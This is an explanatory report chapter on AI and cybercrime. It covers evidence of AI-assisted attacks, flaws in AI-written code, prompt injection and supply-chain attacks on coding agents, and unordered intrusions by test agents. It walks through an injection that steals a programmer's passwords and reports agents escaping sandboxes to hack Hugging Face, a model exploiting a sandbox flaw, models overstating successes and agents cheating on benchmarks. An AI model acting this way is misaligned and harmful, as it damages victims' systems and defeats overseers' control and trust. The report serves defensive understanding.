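The best evidence of misuse is the attacker's conversation with the model. AI developers have these conversations for their own services, and others occasionally find them. In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. Affiliates carry out attacks using a group's software. Ahmed (2026) reported in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* that the servers held AI messages, stolen login details and 46 builds of the program that encrypts victims' files.

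Even a full transcript can give a wrong picture of what an attacker achieved. Claude overstated its successes to the GTG-1002 operators, so an investigator who believed everything it told them would have overcounted the group's successes. A transcript also leaves out anything the attacker does by hand after the conversation ends.

Investigators who can't see an attacker's conversation with an AI model look for traces such as unusually tidy code, very fast reactions or an AI tool on the attacker's server. How much a trace proves depends on how common AI use is. As an invented example, suppose a certain style of comment appears in 90% of the malicious programs that models write and in 10% of those that people write. If models write half of all malicious programs, there is a 90% chance that a model wrote a program with such comments. If models write only 5% of them, the chance is about 32%.

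Now that so many programmers use AI, the same trace is better evidence that a model wrote the code, but it reveals less about the attack, because the attacker may have copied the program from someone else who had used AI. AI use can also be missed, since a careful attacker can delete the comments, and an agent that logs in with a stolen password may leave nothing distinctive.

Victims are in an even weaker position. A fluent phishing email might come from a model or from a person who writes well.

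### What the data on total harm add

Police, insurers and the companies that help victims recover have broader data on attacks, but they seldom know whether the attacker used AI. Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) combines cases from all three groups. Its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Ransomware featured in 48% of them, up from 44% a year earlier, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). The median ransom payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, and 69% of ransomware victims did not pay.

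Exploited software flaws became the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches. That figure covers every exploited flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI to find or exploit it. However, a Verizon (2026) press release presented the change as happening "in an AI world", and headlines on ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) and Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributed all 31% to attackers with AI. Verizon also found that organisations were taking longer to fix their most urgent flaws, which could raise the share even if attackers did not use AI.

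The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately with its figures for 2025. People filed 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime that year and reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to the trade publication PPC Land. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). Victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI, and the FBI thinks the numbers may be too low.

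Most of that money has little to do with hacking. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. They also make up much of the overall total, at $8.6 billion, compared with $435 million for data breaches. The FBI's AI figure therefore mainly measures fraud, as do some of the entries in Miessler's ledger.

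IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) found a 56% increase in "AI-driven attacks", led by deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. The survey behind it covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). Most victims probably could not tell whether their attackers had used AI. IBM (2026) adds that AI-driven attacks cost an average of $1 million more per breach, but attackers may put more effort, and more AI, into large companies whose breaches would be expensive anyway. IBM also sells security products, and the same report credits extensive use of AI and automation with savings of $1.93 million.

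### Why uplift needs a comparison

Even a complete list of AI-assisted attacks would not show how much the AI helped. Suppose a gang uses AI to break into 12 companies in a year. If it would have managed 10 without AI, then AI increased its break-ins by a factor of 1.2, but if it would have managed only two, the factor is six. The attacks, the victims and the gang's conversations with the model could look the same in both cases.

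Anthropic's risk score doesn't solve this problem, although Guru and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of large uplift. The score gives points for technical skill, even though a skilled attacker may need AI the least. They found that removing skill from the score hardly changes the ranking and leaves the top six accounts in the same order. But the other parts of the score measure how serious the misuse was, and none compares that misuse with what the attacker could have done without AI.

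Many attackers could have used existing tools instead of AI. Verizon counted the known malicious programs or hacking tools that already used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. AI may still have saved these attackers time or adapted an old method to a new target, but it rarely gave them something otherwise unavailable.

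Evidence from criminals' own discussions points the same way. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from underground forums. They found that AI mostly helped people who could already program, by replacing the websites and cheat sheets they used to consult. Beginners got little out of it because ready-made scripts were easier to use. The clearest changes were in areas already heavily automated, such as social media bots, and in some romance scams.

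This conflicts with Anthropic's conclusion that AI now carries out advanced steps for less skilled attackers. The findings may differ partly because the studies observed different people. Hughes and colleagues left out state hackers and serious organised crime, and someone who gets good help from an agent has less reason to ask questions on a forum. Their paper also appeared in March 2026, before the most automated attacks of that year. It is still valuable evidence for the period it covers, because it doesn't depend on an AI developer catching anyone.

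Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of entry in the data Verizon analysed, so attackers clearly use AI for it. Yet phishing started 16% of breaches in both of the last two editions of Verizon's report. If AI had made phishing emails much more successful, that share would probably have risen, unless other methods had improved just as quickly. The comparison is rough, and it leaves out fraud against individuals, where AI may help more.

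Researchers can model the missing baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how many attacks various groups would make each year with and without AI, then divides one by the other. The estimated number of attacks generally rises with AI but falls for the most capable espionage groups. These results can show which assumptions matter, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions.

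A developer could better estimate how much its AI helped a gang by comparing how many victims the gang claims before and after losing its accounts. If the number fell, that would suggest the AI had helped. If it didn't, the gang might not have needed the AI, or it might have quickly switched to another model.

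## Flaws in code that AI systems write

Attackers need flaws to exploit whether or not they use AI, and AI systems now write much of the code that may contain those flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a statement from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. Most AI-written code does what the user asked, but on tasks that human programmers had previously got wrong, even the best agents usually leave a flaw in the code. It is much harder to tell whether AI-written code is generally less secure than human-written code.

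### Why working code can be insecure

Suppose the booking company asks an agent to let patients upload referral letters and convert them to PDF. The agent writes code that joins the name of a conversion program and the patient's file name into one line of text, then has the operating system run that line as a command. This works for ordinary file names, but some characters mark the end of one command and the start of another, so a patient who puts them in a file name can make the server run a command of their own. This flaw is called command injection. The standard fix is to pass the program's name and the file name as separate items in a list, so that the system never treats the file name as part of a command.

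Models learn to program largely from public code, which contains many examples of this mistake. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) examined 120 failed attempts by six models and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a real project's code from memory, including its vulnerability.

People who ask a model for code usually describe the feature they want and don't mention security. Tests have the same gap. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests rewards only what those tests check, and a test that uses only ordinary input can pass whether or not the code is safe. Wu and colleagues describe an attempt in which Kimi K3 rebuilt a component that imports data from uploaded archives. The model wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden tests of function. The code failed all four hidden security tests because it used a general text reader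 that also lets the uploaded file create objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed the security tests.

A model may also not know the whole system. For example, whether a page is allowed to show a patient's phone number depends on who will use the page and on the clinic's rules, which may not be in the code.

### Agents copy the flaws around them

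Agents also follow examples in the project they are working on. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects that had contained a memory flaw, removed the code there and asked agents to write the missing code. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and in the other it was insecure. Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower with the insecure examples. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell the most, from 91% to 42%.

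The effect was much smaller in 96 tasks where agents wrote a new web application alongside existing ones that it did not depend on. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their insecure C and C++ code, about three-quarters of the answers attributed it to following similar, equally flawed code elsewhere. Agents can therefore repeat old flaws in new code. But the experiment covers only one round of programming, so it doesn't show how fast flaws would accumulate over years.

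### Early studies of AI assistants

In an early test in 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot tasks where a careless answer would create a flaw. Wu and colleagues put the share of vulnerable answers in such early work at about 40%. This is not an estimate for everyday programming, because the tasks were ones where mistakes were likely.

In a 2022 user study by Perry and colleagues, participants with access to Codex (then an OpenAI model, not its coding agent) introduced more vulnerabilities than a control group and were more confident in their solutions. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) contrasts this with another user study, in which people with AI help wrote more secure code. Both user studies involved assistants far weaker than current agents. Overconfidence may matter more now, because someone who asks an agent to write a whole feature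 may never read the code.

### Benchmarks that score function and security separately

Newer benchmarks test both whether each program works and whether known kinds of attack against it succeed. A program that does nothing would pass the security tests, so the most useful result is the share of tasks on which the code passes both kinds of test.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 392 tasks that involve writing the server side of a web application. In the published version, the best model wrote working code for 62% of the tasks, and on average the researchers could exploit about half of each model's working programs. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) later used AI to write new tasks and tests in the same style.

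*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI and accepting the result with little review.) Human programmers had first written each feature insecurely and then fixed it. In one solution, an AI agent wrote a password check that accepted the right passwords but answered measurably faster for some accounts, so an attacker could work out which usernames existed. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard based on an extended version of SusVibes (*AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*).

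Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each one, an agent had to fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the program.

| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, rerun by von Arx and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% |
| New tasks by von Arx and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% |
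| SusVibes, by Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 12% |
| Extended SusVibes, by Endor Labs, to May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85% | 24% |
| Benchmark by Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25% |

These results depend heavily on the tasks. The share of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code that was secure dropped from 60% to 36% on the new tasks, although it wrote working code about equally often. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so their 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written programs have a flaw.

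The tests can also miss flaws. Von Arx and colleagues ran their own security tests on solutions to the original BaxBench tasks and marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as BaxBench's own tests did. Their results in the table leave out attacks that exhaust a machine's resources, because tests for those were often unreliable.

Newer models write more secure code. On Endor Labs' leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent scaffold wrote working code for 55.3% of tasks and secure working code for 7.8%, so about 14% of its working solutions were secure. That share was about 28% for GPT-5.5 in the programming tool Cursor. By August 2026, the highest score for secure working code had reached 29.0%, with Claude Fable 5, according to Uvik. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so it has an interest in low scores. It has also reported correcting some scores that were too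 high, partly because agents had cheated.

How often AI agents write secure code depends heavily on the type of flaw they need to avoid. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 34% of attempts produced code that was both working and secure when the risk was a memory error, but only 0.7% did when the risk was revealing private information. A check right beside the new code can often prevent a memory error, but agents seldom avoid a flaw when they have to work out who may see what.

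Agents did at least as well on security when they rebuilt a large part of a program as when they wrote a single missing function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads an agent to repeat the original flawed design, which fits the copying that Sun and colleagues found.

### Comparisons with human programmers

SusVibes can't show whether agents are worse than people, because the researchers chose tasks that the original programmers had gotten wrong. Those programmers would score zero, so even an agent that gets 12% right does better. *SecureVibeBench* tries to make the comparison fairer by starting each of its 105 C and C++ tasks from the point where a person introduced the flaw. The best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of them, according to Paper Notes' *SecureVibeBench*, but people had failed all of these tasks too.

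Scans of real projects include ordinary code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of them. Without a comparable scan of human-written files, it is unclear whether that rate is better or worse than that of human programmers.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a project, from AI agents and from people. Across all agents, no type of flaw was more common than in people's code, and two were rarer. One of these was leaving passwords or keys in the code, which happened in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. The rate varied between products, and Claude Code's was 3.3%.

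By contrast, *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found some types of flaw more often in code that appears to be AI-written. It covers changes to the top 1,000 GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. Nearly identical insecure passages also turned up in unrelated projects, which suggests that they came from the same models. The two studies identified AI-written code differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

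*AI Code in the Wild* finds that AI writes mostly tests, documentation and routine code that connects components, while people still write most of the core logic and security settings. Comparing their flaw rates may therefore make AI look safer than it would be if it did the same work as people.

Evidence about ordinary bugs slightly favours agents. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), accepted pull requests from agents contained slightly fewer changes that later led to bugs than those from people. These pull requests had already passed a project's review, so they provide little evidence of what an agent would produce unsupervised. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that programmers undid Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones, but this measure doesn't capture security flaws that nobody has noticed.

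*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI pull requests that drew no discussion and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is a net count, so a pull request that fixes one vulnerability and adds another is included in the 98.53%.

### More code can mean more flaws

Even if AI-written code has fewer flaws per line, a project can end up with more flaws in total:

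new flaws = lines written × flaws per line

If a team writes three times as much code with agents, and each line is a third less likely to contain a flaw, the team still creates twice as many flaws (3 × ⅔). The rate per line helps a manager decide whether a person or an agent should write a feature, but the total is the number of flaws that attackers can look for and maintainers have to fix.

Studies disagree about whether agents make larger changes than people do. In a small sample in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines per change, compared with 28 for people. The median OpenHands change would need about 46% fewer flaws per line to contain no more flaws than the median human one. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also found that AI-assisted changes add more lines. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World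 Repositories* (2026), which matched AI code with similar human code, found that changes involving AI were smaller, though they needed more modification later.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much code a team produces, which depends on how many changes it makes. A thousand extra lines of tests that never run on a public server carry much less risk than a new login page.

### CVEs traced to AI-written code

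Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. It listed 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical in severity. Monthly disclosures rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

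The researchers scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 to AI-written code. Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that this count is a lower bound, and that the remaining flaws weren't necessarily human-written. Many projects remove the traces that identify AI-written code. OpenClaw, for example, has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimated that the true number was five to ten times the lab's count.

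The monthly rise is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more AI-written code, more flaws per line, better tracing or a wider search for flaws. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is harder to find the change that introduced the flaw. A published flaw can be many years old, so the count will take time to reflect the code agents are writing now.

### What makes the code safer

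The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran their tests with an added sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from about 25% to 46%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4-Pro gained only one. The added sentence barely reduced flaws that expose private information, probably because it doesn't specify which information is private.

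More specific advice has had mixed results, because a model trying to avoid security flaws can break the feature it is writing. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share of working solutions fell slightly. When the model had to identify the likely flaws itself, the share of working solutions fell by seven percentage points.

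Models can find many of their own mistakes when asked to look. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, three agents identified the flaw in about 70% of their insecure solutions when asked whether the code had any bugs. They rarely mentioned the flaw unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers asked for reviews only of code that had the flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code.

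*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well agents could judge finished code, some of it correct and some not. The agents' verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The study tested judgments of whether code worked, so models may do better or worse at judging whether it is secure.

A second model may find flaws that the first one missed. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models solved 44% of the tasks securely, compared with 25% for the best single model. No model solved the other 56% securely. Hidden tests identified the secure solutions, though, whereas a real reviewer would have to recognise the flaws without them.

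Security tests give an agent feedback that doesn't depend on its own assessment of the code. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, built a system that looks up likely weaknesses for a task, then writes functional and security tests before writing any code. If the code fails, the model revises it, and the system keeps a revision only if it improves one set of results without harming the other. On short tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code 92.1% of the time with this system. In a separate comparison, the system scored 6.2% higher than Claude Code, which ran the same model with a prompt that stressed security. The tests can only cover weaknesses that the system has identified, and these tasks are far smaller than the ones Wu and colleagues used.

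The choice of software framework also affects how secure the code is, because a framework can handle logins or uploaded files safely by default. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had the two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. The scores depended mostly on the framework. Fixing a project's old flaws before giving it to an agent should also help, since the agent will have fewer bad examples to copy.

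### Invented package names

AI-written code can also be dangerous when every line is correct. Programmers build on packages of reusable code that they download from public registries. A model sometimes names a nonexistent package because the name resembles real ones and fits the task.

When an AI system suggests a package that doesn't exist, installing it usually fails. But many package registries let anyone claim an unused name, so an attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can publish malicious code under it. The next programmer or agent to follow the suggestion then installs the attacker's code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a service they trust.

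Reading the program may not reveal the problem, because the malicious code is in the package. Checking that the package exists isn't enough either, since the attacker may already have created it. A company can reduce the risk by allowing only packages it has approved, or by having a person check the publisher and history of any new package before an agent installs it.

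## Coding agents as a way into their users' systems

Besides getting victims to install malicious packages that an AI system recommended, an attacker can try to take control of the coding agent itself. An agent has to read bug reports, web pages and other people's code, and an attacker may have written any of them. It often runs on a programmer's own computer with the programmer's permissions, so it can open private files and use the passwords and API keys stored there. (An API key is a secret string that gives a program paid access to a service, such as an AI model.) It can also run commands, including ones that send data over the internet.

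### From a hidden instruction to a harmful action

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose the booking company lets anyone report a bug through a form on its website. An attacker submits an ordinary-looking report that also contains an instruction for AI systems. When a programmer asks an agent to go through the new reports and fix the easy bugs, the scaffold fetches the reports and adds them to the text that the model reads. The model takes the attacker's instruction as part of the job, collects the passwords on the programmer's computer and sends them to the attacker. It also fixes the bugs, so the programmer sees only the finished work.

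The attacker didn't need a flaw in the booking program or access to the company's network, and could send the same report to a thousand companies with almost no extra effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on its user's behalf.

Programmers can reliably prevent command injection, the flaw in the earlier example about uploaded referral letters, by keeping the file name separate from the command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because the user's request, the standing instructions and the contents of every file the agent opens all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritize the user's request, but the model still has to infer from the text what it should do, and it can get this wrong.

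A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because programmers expect an agent to follow the installation steps in a project's manual, or the steps in a bug report that reproduce the bug. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Attacks on the software around the model

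Some attackers don't need to mislead the model because they control the software that runs it, or the computer it runs on. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. When a programmer installed one, its malware looked for AI coding tools on the computer and prompted them to search for files that might hold passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted stolen data in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. It had the user's permissions and could have searched the files itself, but using the AI tool saved the attackers from writing a search that would work on every kind of computer.

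A suspected North Korean group used coding agents to spread inside companies it had already entered. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reported that the victims were cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the attackers MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, disclosed the intrusions on 16 November 2026.

*Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack that began with fake recruiters on job sites. They lured employees to fake meeting pages with instructions to run a supposed diagnostic program. Once inside, the attackers changed the Claude Code settings stored with the companies' own code. Anyone who then downloaded that code and started Claude Code in it also downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access. The attackers named their GitHub login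 tokens after Microsoft's Copilot so that the tokens would attract less notice.

A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped this, because the scaffold acted on the altered settings without any decision by the model. The settings also came from the company's own repository, which its programmers had good reason to trust.

Attackers have also tampered with the agents' add-ons and distribution channels. In October 2026, a compromised copy of the official Claude Code extension appeared on the marketplace of the programming tool Cursor. It gave the attacker lasting remote access to programmers' computers until a new version replaced it, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported in May that criminals were distributing malicious "skills"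 (add-ons) for the agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw has broad access to its user's machine, so a malicious one can run commands and copy local files.

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular programming projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from different AI developers. The group planted malware that stole cloud and GitHub credentials, and made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs. LiteLLM was an especially useful target because one installation may hold keys to several AI services. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that in early 2026 attackers were using familiar supply-chain methods on the software around the leading models, and had made no breakthrough against the models themselves.

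### What a stolen AI key is worth

According to Anthropic, a stolen AI key gives a criminal loot, computing power and cover. The criminal can sell the key to other criminals or use it to run agents at the victim's expense. Because the attacker pays nothing for tokens, even a break-in that earns very little can be worth attempting.

A stolen key hides the attacker because the AI developer sees the requests as coming from a legitimate customer. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. If the developer blocks a stolen key, it also cuts off the customer, and the attacker may switch to another key.

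Criminals get many keys without breaking into anything. Customers accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps, websites and chatbots, which criminals search constantly. Other keys come from people who thought they were buying discounted access. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

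Attackers can also get AI access without stealing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked Chinese hackers using freely available programs that pool many AI accounts behind one connection, and others trying to automate creating new accounts. Pooling spreads one attacker's work over many accounts, so each account may look normal.

The clearest case of someone using prompt injection to steal keys involves GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. Anthropic reports that the attacker planted instructions in material processed by an AI company's automated testing system. The system then exposed its credentials, including live keys to several developers' models. The attacker immediately used those keys to continue attacking the company and unrelated targets.

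GTG-50020 then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, changing them slightly for each. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed, and Anthropic says the attacker never entered its own systems. The campaign still shows how easily an attacker can reuse an injection when many companies build similar systems.

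### How often prompt injection works

For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that tries to make a coding agent follow a hidden instruction. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic tested the model against each version with and without "probes", which inspect the text that a tool returns and flag anything resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it.

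| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original Shade | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The probes cut the success rate by more than three-quarters in both tests, but the stronger attacker could still succeed in almost every scenario by trying repeatedly. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and would run a growing risk of being noticed over 200 attempts.

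The success rate also varies widely between scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 98% of scenarios (1 − 0.9795²⁰⁰), but the actual figure was 45%. Some tasks are therefore much safer than average and others much more dangerous, and a company can't tell from the average which kind its own agent performs.

Part of the weakness came from another safeguard, meant to stop users themselves from misusing the model. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Without probes, all of the stronger attacker's successes came from responses by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filters had already diverted the requests that looked most suspicious.

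Attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 depended heavily on the test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reported a success rate of 0.56% for Shade without probes. The September card reported a higher rate of 2.68% for the original attacker, probably because the newer test included answers from the fallback model. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts.

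A separate Gray Swan benchmark, built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI developers, compares models from different companies. It uses a fixed set of attacks that people devised in public competitions, and covers office-style tasks as well as coding. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. After Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks, the September figures were 4.8% for Opus 5, 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers.

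Claude's lead is large, but Anthropic published the comparison, and the other developers' models may have had different safeguards switched on. Results from fixed attacks are also weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts. On this benchmark's coding tasks, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% after 15 attempts, far below what either version of Shade achieved.

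Other developers have published less. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent task and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for Gemini 3. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6, which TechRepublic covered in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The model resisted injections well in direct chat but failed more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for a coding agent.

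### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since some injections will succeed, it makes sense to restrict what an agent can do afterwards. The attack on the booking company required an agent that could read a stranger's text, open a file of passwords and send data out. An agent that only sorts bug reports doesn't need the passwords or unrestricted internet access, and removing either would have stopped this theft. Agents that install packages or publish updates are harder to restrict because they need internet access and some credentials. A company can still limit them to a short list of approved addresses and to keys that work for only one project.

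An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate machine, or a walled-off part of one, in which the agent works. It protects the programmer's other files, but not secrets inside the sandbox itself. GTG-50020, for example, got live keys out of an AI company's sandbox. Sandboxes can also have flaws. An outside tester found Fable 5.1 using such a flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach, with no attacker involved. The success rates in the system cards measure how often an agent obeyed an injection, not how much damage a good sandbox would have prevented.

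Many agents ask the user before they run a command. This works if the user reads and understands each request, but someone who sees a hundred harmless requests in a day may approve the next without looking, or tell the agent to stop asking. Saved approvals have also exposed passwords and other credentials. Claude Code stores the commands a user has approved, including any passwords in them, and some programmers published those records along with their projects. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

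Claude Code now leaves many of these decisions to "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous-looking actions. An attack has to get past both. In a hypothetical example where the probes miss 20% of attacks and the second filter misses 10%, only 2% get through if the misses are unrelated. They may be related, though, because an attack in which every step looks routine could well get past both.

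In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack in 110 scenarios beat Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger looked for a new attack on Claude Code and found one that, by Rehberger's account, beat auto mode 80% of the time with Opus 5. That isn't a typical success rate, because Rehberger selected the attack for having worked. It does show that a perfect score against known attacks doesn't rule out new ones that succeed.

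Extensions can also be digitally signed, which lets a computer check who published them and whether anyone has changed them since. This stops a stranger from passing off an altered copy as the original, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the publisher's account or inserts the malware before the publisher signs. It also doesn't protect settings kept in a company's own repository. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) recommends restricting who can change an agent's settings and reviewing each change, much as careful companies already do with their code.

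Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as strictly as the credentials for their live systems. That means keeping keys out of code and apps, giving each application its own key with a spending limit, and cancelling a key when its use looks suspicious. Replacing a key doesn't help while the thief's malware is still on the machine. The software from one fake reseller kept capturing new logins after victims had reset their accounts and sending them to the attacker.

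## Intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered

AI agents can also break into other people's systems without an attacker directing them. In 2026 several AI developers admitted that their models had entered real organisations' systems after being asked to solve a test exercise or research something. The people running the agents often learned about it only weeks or months later.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

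The case that prompted other developers to check their own tests involved Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test of how well agents exploit software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but the agents got onto the internet and left one another messages on a shared internal service.

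Some of the agents then looked on outside platforms for help with their tasks. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its own involvement on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted by the time OpenAI noticed. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled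 a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance.

### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three intrusions in 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

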